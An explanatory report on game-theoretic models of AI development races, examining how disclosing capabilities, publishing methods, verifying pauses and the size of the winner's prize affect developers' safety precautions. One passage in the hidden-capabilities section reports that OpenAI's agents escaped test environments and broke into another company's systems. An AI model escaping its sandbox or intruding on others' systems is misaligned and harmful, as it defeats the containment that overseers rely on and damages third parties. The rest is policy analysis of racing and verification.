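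Nobody has measured decisiveness (m) for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Today's leading models are mostly improvements on earlier models, which suggests fairly high decisiveness, though a new training method could change who leads. If decisiveness rises as a technology matures, disclosing capabilities is safest early on.

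Publishing methods could itself make a race more decisive. A developer that knows a rival's methods doesn't have to discover them, so success would depend less on luck and more on chips, staff and willingness to skip tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model this effect. If it occurs, disclosing capabilities could become harmful in a race where it would otherwise have helped.

### Missiles and satellites

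Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was well ahead, and the Americans responded by building missiles faster. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to their 40, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

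The Soviet Union had not proved its claim about its capabilities, so the United States was still acting on a guess. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. That seems plausible, although the Soviet Union had little reason to prove that it had so few missiles. An AI company with a strong reputation would likewise have little reason to prove that its model was weak.

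The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 demonstrated a real capability, and the competitors were close. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but made it a priority after the launch. A rushed attempt failed that December, and the first American success came in January 1958. South Africa, in contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and built bombs without setting off a race with its rivals.

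The cases fit the model's predictions, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. The cases also show more clearly how fast governments moved than how much safety they gave up. For example, the United States could have built 1,000 missiles without neglecting safety. To test the model properly, historians would need to know which precautions each programme skipped and whether its leaders skipped them because of what they had learned about the other side.

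### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the original model, only the winner's precautions affect safety. But a losing developer can have an accident before the race is over, or copy the winner's system and run it carelessly. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety. The winner's weight, w, ranges from 0.5, where both count equally, to 1, as in the original model, and the loser's weight is 1 − w.

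The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share grows, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions but still bears the full loss in performance. Each state therefore has a reason to leave safety to the other. Economists see the same problem with pollution, where each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit.

The effect can be large. When states don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the safety they choose at full enmity is proportional to w, the weight on the winner's safety. If µ is 1 and there is no luck, two states each choose safety of 0.5 when only the winner's safety counts and 0.25 when both states' safety counts equally, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Safety falls less at lower enmity, because a state then gains something from making its rival's victory safe.

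Some states do become more careful. A state that expects to lose has reason to worry about safety if its own accidents can harm it, but not if only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain in a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum that this effect is weaker than the temptation to leave safety to others. They suggest that policymakers focus on the stronger developers, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

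This is narrower than Bostrom's advice that every contender should have safety techniques. The two are compatible if developers lose nothing by sharing techniques. But in the model, a state chooses between precautions and performance, and the model does not include techniques that let everyone take precautions with less loss of performance. Its result is a reason to be wary of relying on other developers to be careful. It gives no reason to keep safety techniques from laggards.

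### How much depends on the assumptions

Both models assume a single race with one winner. That is more realistic for a technology that gives its first owner lasting control over everyone else than for one that several companies can sell. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that losing is much less frightening if AI does not provide a decisive strategic advantage. Readers of *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the original model, added that developers profit from being ahead at every stage, well before anyone builds superintelligence. A company that can come second this year and first the next has less reason to take risks with any one system, but it is tempted to cut corners more often.

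Enmity is low when competitors can tolerate coming second. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute enmity to hostility between the competitors and to the size of the advantage that the technology gives. They think the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Even bitter enemies would probably not take great risks to finish a slightly better fighter jet first. Publishing methods is more likely to reduce the enmity that comes from the technology's advantage, since a rival that knows how the winner's system works may be able to copy it.

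Full enmity also means that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. For most people, human extinction would be far worse than a foreign government or another company winning. If a state values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −9, then losing is worth 0.9 on the original scale, where a disaster is 0 and winning is 1. Enmity is then only 0.1. With two teams, public capabilities and µ = 1, the risk of disaster falls from 67% under full enmity to about 10%.

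*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race, where racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause, even without an agreement. If they fear it somewhat less, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. When the states are nearly level and neither fears catastrophe enough, both race.

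Publishing methods could make that last outcome more likely by making states more evenly matched. Disclosing capabilities could make it less likely if it convinced governments that the danger was real, because states act on the risk they perceive. Both sides would have to be convinced, because in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that cares a lot about disasters still cuts its precautions when it faces a rival that cares less.

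The race models also treat capability as given, although developers choose how much to spend on it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make the outcome safer depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off for having built AGI. A published method that let every firm do more with its chips might act like extra resources, so it could make the outcome either safer or less safe. The original model cannot show this because a team that gets stronger decides only how much of its new strength to give up for safety.

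Perhaps the most important simplification is that each team chooses its safety only once. A reader of *AI arms race* objected that a lab might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe that their current work could kill everyone. Learning about its own progress could then reduce the risk, contrary to the model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also describes the original model as static, with firms deciding once and for all. In the paper's own model, firms can change speed at any time, and they find it harder to hold back together when capabilities are hidden. A developer that expects its rival to notice and respond has a reason for restraint that is missing from a model with a single choice.

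## What race models say about seeing whether a rival has stopped

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but expected such a deal to be hard to enforce. A company can act on this preference only if it can tell whether its rivals have stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that watch one another and respond, rather than each choosing once and for all. Much then depends on transparency, meaning how quickly one developer learns that another has stopped or advanced.

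### Two firms that can each stop once

Two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. Each firm earns more the further it has advanced and less the further its rival has advanced. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster depends on the leading firm's technology. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

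At some point the danger grows so large that a firm would rather stop than advance, provided its rival has stopped too. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms see each other's decisions instantly, neither ever goes past this point. Suppose both reach it and one stops. The other sees this and stops too, because it has no reason to go on alone. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping, and it prefers that to both firms continuing. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, because each stop leads to the next.

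This latest stopping point depends on how strongly the firms compete. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the prize available to a firm grows at rate β as its technology improves, and γ measures how sensitive the firm's share of the prize is to its lead. If γ is 0, the firms split the prize evenly whatever they do. If γ is positive and a firm edges ahead of an equal rival, its share grows at a proportional rate of γ/2, so its profits grow at β + γ/2.

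The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ. After time t it is λ₀e^(κt). A firm has reason to stop when the hazard catches up with the growth of its profits, so the latest stopping point is

t = (1/κ) log((β + γ/2)/λ₀).

With β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, the firms stop at time log(1.5)/0.4, or about 1.0, when γ is 0, and at log(4)/0.4, or about 3.5, when γ is 1. Adding up the hazard until then gives a 22% chance of disaster before the firms stop when γ is 0 and a 78% chance when γ is 1.

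So firms that see each other perfectly can still run a very large risk. In some equilibria one firm stops earlier, but with γ = 1 the firm in front always continues to at least 1.9, by which time the chance of disaster is 44%. Transparency limits the race, but the firms would need a binding agreement to stop at the time that suits them both. They would choose a common stopping time of 1.0, because neither gains share when both advance together.

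### When news of a stop travels slowly

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. A firm that stops first loses business to a rival that is still improving and remains exposed to any disaster the rival might cause. If the delay is long enough, stopping alone is worse than racing on. Each firm may then race forever because it expects the other to, which makes disaster certain.

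Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an example in which disaster comes after one period of racing on average (a hazard of 1). An immediate joint stop is worth 10 times a firm's current profit per period, endless racing is worth 1.18 times, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74 times. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average. A joint stop is worth so much more than a race that even very slow monitoring rules out endless racing.

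Less extreme figures make speed more important. If the hazard is 0.6 and the firms discount future profits at 30% per period instead of 10%, the same formula gives a limit of about 2.3 periods. Above the limit, endless racing is the worst possible outcome but not the only one, since the firms could still stop together if each expected the other to.

Below the limit, both firms eventually stop in this example, but each would prefer the other to stop first, because the second to stop gets a little further ahead before it learns that its rival has stopped. Faster news shrinks this advantage. Once the news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the latest stopping point is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

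### Trust that the rival will stop

So far each firm has been sure that its rival is rational, which in this model means that the rival would stop once stopping was in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other will never stop, whatever it sees. A real company might suspect this of a competitor whose leaders do not believe in the danger, or of a government that would accept any risk to win.

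Two cautious firms can still both stop on an expected date without waiting for proof that the other has stopped, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out. If firms find out sooner, a firm loses less by stopping first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But a firm also loses less by ignoring the expected date and waiting for proof, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

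The table applies their formulas to the example with a hazard of 1. Each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The values are again multiples of current profit per period.

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | Stop on the expected date | Ignore the date and wait for proof | Stop first, with no date | Never stop, with no date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 periods | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
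| 1 period | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Half a period | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If a firm takes four periods to see that its rival has stopped, stopping on the date is better than waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, so rational firms can stop together. With a delay of one period, waiting for proof is better, so the date no longer gets them to stop together. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so neither firm ever stops. With a delay of half a period, stopping first is slightly better than never stopping, so endless racing is no longer certain.

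The recovery is weak at first. With the half-period delay, Fudenberg and Koh can prove only that two rational firms race forever at most 90% of the time. Even with instant news, that limit falls only to 30%. Greater trust lowers it far more. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is rational, the limit is below 1% even with the half-period delay.

In this example, faster news can do harm only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. With the less extreme figures used above, the range is 57% to 70%, which is easier to imagine among competing companies. A regulator that sped up the reporting of pauses could therefore break a fragile understanding between companies, unless it made reporting much faster or gave them more reason to trust one another. Openness about goals and governance might create some of that trust.

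Two assumptions probably make stopping look easier than it is. One is that the danger ends when the firms stop, but a company that has paused training may still be running a dangerous model. If the danger continued at the level the firms had reached, stopping would prevent only further increases. The hazard in the earlier example grows at 40%, so its proportional increase could never outweigh profits growing at 80%. With γ = 1, there would be no latest stopping point.

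Stopping is also permanent in the model, whereas a company can resume training whenever it likes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that threats to resume might keep firms racing beyond the old limit or persuade them to stop well before it.

### Racing or pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh drop both assumptions. Each firm can choose any speed from zero to one and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can happen until the threshold catches up, even if both firms have paused.

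A firm can either race, going at full speed whatever happens, or pace, increasing capability only as fast as safety work can match. Under the pacing strategy, two firms with equal capability race up to the threshold and then rise with it. If they are a little above it, they pause until it reaches them, but if they are too far above, they race. A firm that is behind always races to catch up. The leader may push ahead for a while, but if it is close enough to the threshold, it then pauses until its rival or the threshold reaches it.

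Which strategy can last depends on the hazard of racing. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow as it advances, and β the rate at which its rival's progress reduces them. The ranges are:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium. The danger is too small to outweigh the profits that both firms gain from going faster.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. What the firms do depends on what they expect of each other.
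- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. The danger is so great that the leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

Where the hazard varies with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing equally unattractive.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle range, and a discount rate of 3, two level firms each get 0.40 from pacing and about 0.34 from racing, so both prefer to pace. But a firm with a small lead gets slightly less from slowing down alone than from racing, because its rival catches up and then keeps racing. Each firm therefore needs to know that the other will slow down in response if it does.

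Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.9 and the hazard stays at 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Firms give up less by pacing because they can move almost as fast without taking the risk. This gives developers another reason to share safety techniques, though Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety progress as given.

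Firms can also sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also took account of their opponent's earlier moves, so strategies of this kind have some basis in how people behave. But firms that can see and punish each other may instead take turns at risky development, which in some cases earns them more than pacing and leaves everyone else exposed to the danger.

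### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

A firm's threat to race if its rival races works only if the firm finds out in time. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm sees its rival's models only when they are deployed, a fixed time L after they were built. A firm that breaks the understanding can then race undetected for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g). Because both firms have the same top speed, the rival can never catch up.

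Pacing is possible at any lag when the hazard is above the top boundary, and impossible below the bottom one, however open firms are. Between the boundaries, it is possible only if the lag L is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.61 units of time. With a constant hazard of 0.6, it is about 0.09, because a smaller danger makes cheating more attractive and firms need to detect cheating sooner.

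Companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones, so the lag is real. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening it by placing an evaluator such as METR inside each company. The evaluator would also need permission to report quickly, because a months-long redaction process like the one Planned Obsolescence described at METR could prevent it from warning a rival in time.

This version assumes that hidden models bring neither profit nor danger until a firm deploys them. That understates the danger, since OpenAI's agents have already escaped from test environments and broken into another company's systems. If unreleased models are dangerous, a firm that cheats bears some of the risk sooner, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rival also faces a danger it cannot see, which gives it more reason to want access.

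### How long a lead lasts during a pause

A developer that sees a rival break an agreement still needs time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out how much time a lead provides. A follower that learns from the leader slows down as it gets closer, because there is less left to learn. A leader six months ahead can therefore pause for longer than the usual estimate of six months.

Suppose a follower covers an amount a each month through its own research and also closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. If the leader halts with a gap of G, the follower catches up after (1/δ) log(1 + δG/a) months. If the follower was six months behind, kept pace with the leader, and got 80% of its progress from the leader's knowledge, then in months of progress G is 6, a is 0.2 and δ is 0.133. The leader can pause for about twelve months before this follower catches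 up. A follower that relied only on its own research and kept the same constant speed would catch up in six months.

The same reasoning applies when a leader slows to half speed for safety. If the rival's speed does not depend on the leader, a six-month lead lasts twelve months. In Gan's example, the follower slows too because it has less to copy, and its own research alone is slower than the leader at half speed. The lead shrinks towards about two and a quarter months but never disappears, at least while the follower's own research does not speed up.

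These figures rest on a judgement about how much the follower depends on the leader, which nobody has measured directly. Gan takes the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* and infers the high dependence from them.

### Why an agreement may run out of time

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the leader has less and less time to respond if the follower cheats. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, so a follower that trains in secret catches up faster the later it starts. It would need 12 months to reach the paused leader if it started when the agreement began, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started two years later. The leader has to discover the breach and restart its own programme within that time.

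Inspections can deter cheating without catching every breach, as long as they catch enough to make cheating worse on average than cooperating. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. Before the cost of inspections, cheating is on average no better than cooperating if the chance of being caught in time is about 32%, even though about two in three attempts would still succeed.

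As the time available to detect a breach shrinks, the countries need more intensive inspections to keep the same chance of catching one. Eventually the inspections cost more than cooperation is worth. With Gan's figures, this happens nearly 19 months into the pause, when a secret programme could catch up in less than 6.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to about 32 months. If the countries take two months to restart after discovering a breach, the agreement lasts about 11 months.

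The two countries can also extend the agreement to about 25 months by doing equal amounts of safety research during the pause, which makes cooperation safer and so more valuable. That is still much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan.

The agreement can fail because a race would be too dangerous. Gan's physical model puts the risk of catastrophe in a full race at 80%, compared with 40% in the agreement example. At that risk, a leader that discovers cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, and the follower knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter cheating. The agreement becomes workable only after about six months of safety research make a race survivable enough that the threat is believable, and it stops working at about ten months.

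The agreement's duration also depends on the assumption that even a temporary lead is decisive. If the leader observed a 36-month pause while the follower cheated from the start, the follower would overtake the leader for a time, but the leader would still be first to build AI that outperforms scientists in every field. A government would therefore have less reason to cheat if it cared only about building such AI first than if it could use a brief lead to disable its rival's programme.

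### If publication helps the follower

These models give developers good reasons to disclose pauses and internal capabilities, except where trust is so fragile that faster news disrupts an expected stopping date. They don't make as strong a case for publishing methods. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may learn that a rival has stopped or how far it has advanced, but never how to copy what it did.

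Gan models the spread of knowledge but not the decision to publish. If publication made knowledge spread faster, a leader that paused alone would have less time before its rival caught up. In the simple formula above, with the same starting gap, doubling δ cuts the catch-up time from about 12 months to 8. It also cuts the lead kept by a developer moving at half speed from about two and a quarter months to one. In the fuller model, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to nearly 15.

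Publication could also bring the two countries level before they agreed to pause. Either could then get ahead as soon as it cheated, so how long the agreement worked would depend on how large a lead a cheater needed to do lasting harm. If it needed twelve months of full-speed progress, Gan finds that the agreement would work for about 12 months instead of 19. If it needed only six, the agreement would not work at all at the same inspection cost. A follower that gained computing power as well as methods would be even harder to restrain. If it had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months through its own research alone.

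But publication might make cheating less rewarding. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that races in secret keeps the extra lead it gains forever. Suppose instead that its rival could use the published methods to catch up as soon as it discovered the cheating, and both then raced. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, the longest detection lag that allows pacing would rise from 0.61 to about 1.06, because cheating would bring only a temporary advantage.

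Publication can protect a firm that pauses only if the rival that secretly keeps training publishes its methods, and that rival has strong reasons not to. A careful leader that published voluntarily would shorten its own pause without gaining protection from a secretive rival. Auditors who could make both firms hand over their methods might provide that protection, but they could also report the hidden training directly.

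## How the size of the winner's prize changes the effect of openness

Developers cut safety tests, or cheat on a pause, because they gain from finishing first. If rivals could copy the winner, first place might be worth less, and developers would have less reason to take risks for it. Whether publishing methods has this effect depends on what the winner gains and how quickly.

The developer that wins the race might get only temporary profit, by charging more until competitors catch up. It might get lasting market dominance, if customers stay even after rivals offer an equally good product. Or it might get a decisive advantage, meaning enough military or political power to stop anyone else from catching up.

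If publishing a method cuts the time rivals need to match it from twelve months to three, the winner's temporary profit falls greatly. But publication prevents a decisive advantage only if the winner would need between three and twelve months to secure one. It makes no difference if the winner needs one month, because rivals can't copy the method in time, or if the winner needs two years, because rivals would catch up first even if the method stayed secret.

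### Prices and market shares

Temporary profit can disappear quickly, as AI prices show. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks what developers charge per million input tokens. OpenAI charged $15 for its reasoning model o1, and DeepSeek then charged $0.55 for R1, whose weights anyone could download. In early 2025, the price of reasoning models in Du's data fell below that of ordinary models, but one quarter later it was back at $10, about 23 times the ordinary price.

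Du finds a similar difference over longer periods. Prices for the cheapest models halved about every 1.1 years, while prices for the most expensive ones showed no steady decline. So competition seems to eliminate the profit on a given level of ability, but a developer with a better model can still charge a lot for it.

Open weights can also lower prices for customers who never use them, because a company can't charge much more than it costs to run a free alternative unless its own service is better. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored prices in China since early 2025, even for users who never switched.

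This could slow a race, because each win brings less profit, or speed it up, because a developer that wants to keep earning a premium has to win again sooner. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that American companies responded to Moonshot's Kimi K3 with rapid product releases. That fits a faster race, although the companies may have planned those releases already.

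So far the market has not been winner-take-all. Du estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% between early 2023 and early 2026, and that DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months. A standard index of concentration, which sums the squares of companies' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized companies to about five. The four largest companies still had 81% of the market. The three datasets that Du describes cover prices and the models themselves but not sales, so these shares are less certain than the prices.

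Early leadership therefore did not give OpenAI lasting control of the market. But a company can keep customers through advantages that have little to do with its model and that competitors do not get by downloading weights. Taboga lists bundled software, the trouble of switching, private data, the capacity to serve many users, and trust in the supplier.

Share prices after two Chinese releases fit this account. Shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 17% over the days when investors reacted to R1. Over the days around Kimi K3's release in July 2026, Nvidia fell 4.6%, while the Chinese AI companies Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell 35% and 17%. Taboga thinks R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI would need, whereas K3 mainly hurt companies that sold similar models and had little else to protect them. Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses outside AI, hardly moved. Other news also affected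 share prices in both periods, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran in July 2026, so the releases may explain only part of these changes.

Open weights do not guarantee a price collapse. Kimi K3, for example, was not especially cheap. Moonshot charged half as much per output token as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used a lot of tokens. Running the same set of tests cost 29% less with K3 than with Sol, but over three times as much as with GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

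Customers also choose on more than price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that a model's price was only weakly related to how much people used it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that the share of open models changes with their relative price and capability. Open models compete with closed ones but have not made models interchangeable.

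All this evidence concerns released models more than published methods. A company can start selling access to an open-weight model within days, while a published method helps only companies that can afford to train with it. Publishing methods alone would probably reduce commercial profits more slowly than releasing models, and would do little to weaken the advantages that come from customers and distribution.

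### Computing power or the last idea

If every developer had the same methods, someone could still win a large prize. Bostrom thought the likely winner would depend on whether hardware or software was limiting AI progress.

If hardware is the bottleneck, openness favours whoever has the most computing power. Bostrom expected this to keep influence over AI closer to the existing distribution of wealth and political power, because money can buy chips, many countries have some, and governments can partly control them. A secret breakthrough might happen in a single laboratory. Someone who would rather have AI controlled by governments, existing elites and ordinary people than by one successful company might therefore favour publishing methods.

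If the bottleneck is software, openness may instead help small groups. Enough computing power may already exist, with only one idea missing, and a small group has a much better chance of supplying that idea when everyone shares the others.

In the earlier example from Bostrom's model of discovery, with five ideas to find, a company with 100 researchers is about 13,000 times as likely as a group of ten to find all five within a year, although neither is likely to. If researchers have already published four, the company is only about seven times as likely as the group to find the fifth in that time. Twenty groups of ten would together be twice as likely as the company to find it first.

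*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80–90% of performance differences between today's frontier models to training compute, which suggests that hardware matters more than proprietary techniques at the frontier. Across all the models in the study, company-specific effects explain 14–18% of the differences. Proprietary techniques matter more among smaller models, where some developers need up to 61 times as much computing power as others to reach the same performance.

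Moonshot's experience also shows the value of chips. Kimi K3 was an excellent model, but Taboga reports that the small company had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone who wanted one.

If hardware remains the bottleneck, publishing methods would make the best-equipped developers more alike, but it would not give every developer a chance to finish first. The best-equipped developers would still have a reason to rush if the prize were large. But a study of existing models cannot rule out an idea that greatly reduces the computing power needed. AI systems that do research also blur Bostrom's distinction between hardware and ideas as the bottleneck, because a company with more chips can run more of these systems and so has more chances to find the last idea.

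### One winner or many

Preventing one group from taking everything is a reason for openness even if openness does not slow the race. Bostrom accepted that sharing methods would make a monopoly on advanced AI less likely, which might let more people's preferences influence the future. But he worried about what many powerful actors might do to one another and to everyone else.

At some stage, technology may make attack much easier than defence. Bostrom's example is an engineered organism that is cheap to create and very expensive to protect against. Suppose each actor that can make one has a 0.1% chance per year of releasing it, by accident or on purpose. Over fifty years, the chance of a release would be about 10% with two such actors and 39% with ten. This danger continues after the race is over, unlike the danger of rushing to finish first.

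Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses a related disagreement over whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive abilities to more people. Publishing methods looks more attractive if the main danger is one state gaining control over the others, but it might make things worse if the main danger is that many people could cause great destruction.

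Bostrom also worried about digital minds, meaning AI systems whose welfare might matter. Competing owners would have reason to keep copying digital workers until another copy earned no more than it cost to run, which could leave them working as hard as possible for very little. A country that passed laws to protect them might lose the work to other countries, since software is easy to move.

Both problems would be easier to solve with what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making body. Many people could share control of a singleton, so it need not be a dictatorship, and someone could oppose a takeover by one company while still wanting the world to be able to act together. Bostrom thought openness made both a takeover and this ability to act together less likely, and he tentatively judged its overall political effect to be negative for someone trying to minimize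 existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe).

### When coming second costs less

Roussel and colleagues include the size of the prize in their model of two states that each pause or race. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore gets nothing at W = 1 and as much as the winner at W = 0. In a catastrophe, each state suffers a loss of C, which can be greater than 1.

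If two equally strong states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. In the example with little technological uncertainty, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance to 82%, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. The table applies the paper's formulas to this example. An outcome is stable if it is a Nash equilibrium. In the last two rows, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

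| Strength of the two states | Winner's advantage (W) | Pausing together is stable if C is at least | Racing together is stable if C is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| One well ahead | 1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| One well ahead | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

A smaller prize helps in every case, because it takes less fear of catastrophe to make the states pause. But publishing methods would also make the states more equal. Suppose C is 2 and publication moves the states from the third row to the second. Before publication, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Afterwards, both could pause or both could race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Publication would make a joint pause possible, but the leader would no longer have a reason to pause if it expected its rival to race.

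*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents another model of two states, in which the size of the disaster does not affect who rushes. Deploying AGI first costs I. With probability π the system works and produces a value V, of which the second state gets a share S. Otherwise, both states suffer a disaster of size D, whichever one caused it. D therefore cancels out when a state compares going first with going second, and the state prefers to go first once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π).

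For example, let I be 1, π be 0.8 and D be 10. If the winner takes everything, each state wants to go first once V exceeds 1.25, even though going first has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds 3.75. At V = 2, a state expects to lose 1.4 by going first and 2 by letting its rival go first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A larger disaster widens this range because it raises only the upper threshold.

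Giving the loser a share of the value shrinks this region. If the second state gets 20% of the value, neither wants to go first until V reaches about 2.1. If it gets 40%, they wait until V reaches 6.25, which is when deployment becomes worthwhile for the two states combined.

Publishing methods might give the second state a share of the prize by letting it build its own system. But Tan expects that share to be close to zero for AGI because the winner would quickly dominate. The paper recommends dividing the proceeds through an agreement called a windfall clause, which does not require anyone to publish methods. However, a winner that dominates its rivals might be powerful enough to refuse to pay.

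Tan's result depends on a rival deploying just as soon, and with just as much risk, even if a state holds back. If the rival would wait too, as firms do in some of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria, holding back reduces the danger, and the size of the disaster matters again.

A state that thinks its rival is less careful has an extra reason to go first. With the same figures, if the winner takes everything, a state that thinks its own system has an 80% chance of working and its rival's has a 70% chance would deploy at any positive value of V. Sharing safety techniques could remove this extra reason by making the rival's system safer.

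Openness about capabilities may make the race safer at first but more dangerous later. Tan expects a state to take more time for safety if it can verify that its rival is far from AGI. But a state that sees its rival about to win everything might immediately deploy an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with giving the loser a share of the prize.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

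Gan separates three reasons a company goes faster: it prefers profits sooner, it bears only part of the danger it creates, and it wants to beat its rivals to a commercial prize. In the main example, one of three racing labs accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over time) by at least 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 comes from wanting profits sooner, 0.005 from ignoring the danger to the other two labs, and 0.075 from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule for all three labs, only the first reason would remain.

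The contest's share is large partly because Gan chose the value of a head start so that the labs would devote half their computing power to capability research. The result shows how much the prize would have to matter to explain a race that fast, but does not measure how much it matters to real companies.

In the main example, the prize makes up half of what the labs stand to gain, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. The risk falls to 49% if the prize makes up a quarter and rises to 81% if it makes up three quarters. With no contest, the risk is 12%.

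The prize matters less if AI is less dangerous to begin with. Gan measures how much of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule is explained by the contest. The result depends on whether Gan removes the contest before or after making each lab count all the danger it creates. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the difference if full-speed development carries a 75% risk, and 44% if it carries a 25% risk.

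Publishing methods after a delay might make a head start less valuable without ending the contest. In Gan's example, a lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning the prize. Halving the underlying sensitivity to arrival time cuts the risk from 75% to 49%.

Publication might also bring in new labs. If a head start kept its full value, a fourth lab would raise the risk from 75% to 81%. But Gan's formulas imply that if publication halved the sensitivity, even five labs would race less hard than three do now. The model therefore gives some support to partial openness, provided labs cannot respond by cutting safety work, which Gan holds fixed.

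*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models firms that can shift resources from safety to speed. In the model, when more firms divide the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed and less on safety. If publication let new firms compete for the same chips and researchers, it could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if each firm had less to gain from winning.

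Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris account (2026) that firms in this model may race even at an expected loss. Another firm's catastrophe would hurt them anyway, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The authors also find that a firm can slow its competitors by credibly committing to slow down itself. Publishing a method is not such a commitment, because the firm can still race to find the next one.

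## Whether evenly matched developers cut more safety corners

The case for withholding methods rests partly on the claim that close races are the most dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, so publishing a method that narrows the gap makes a disaster more likely.

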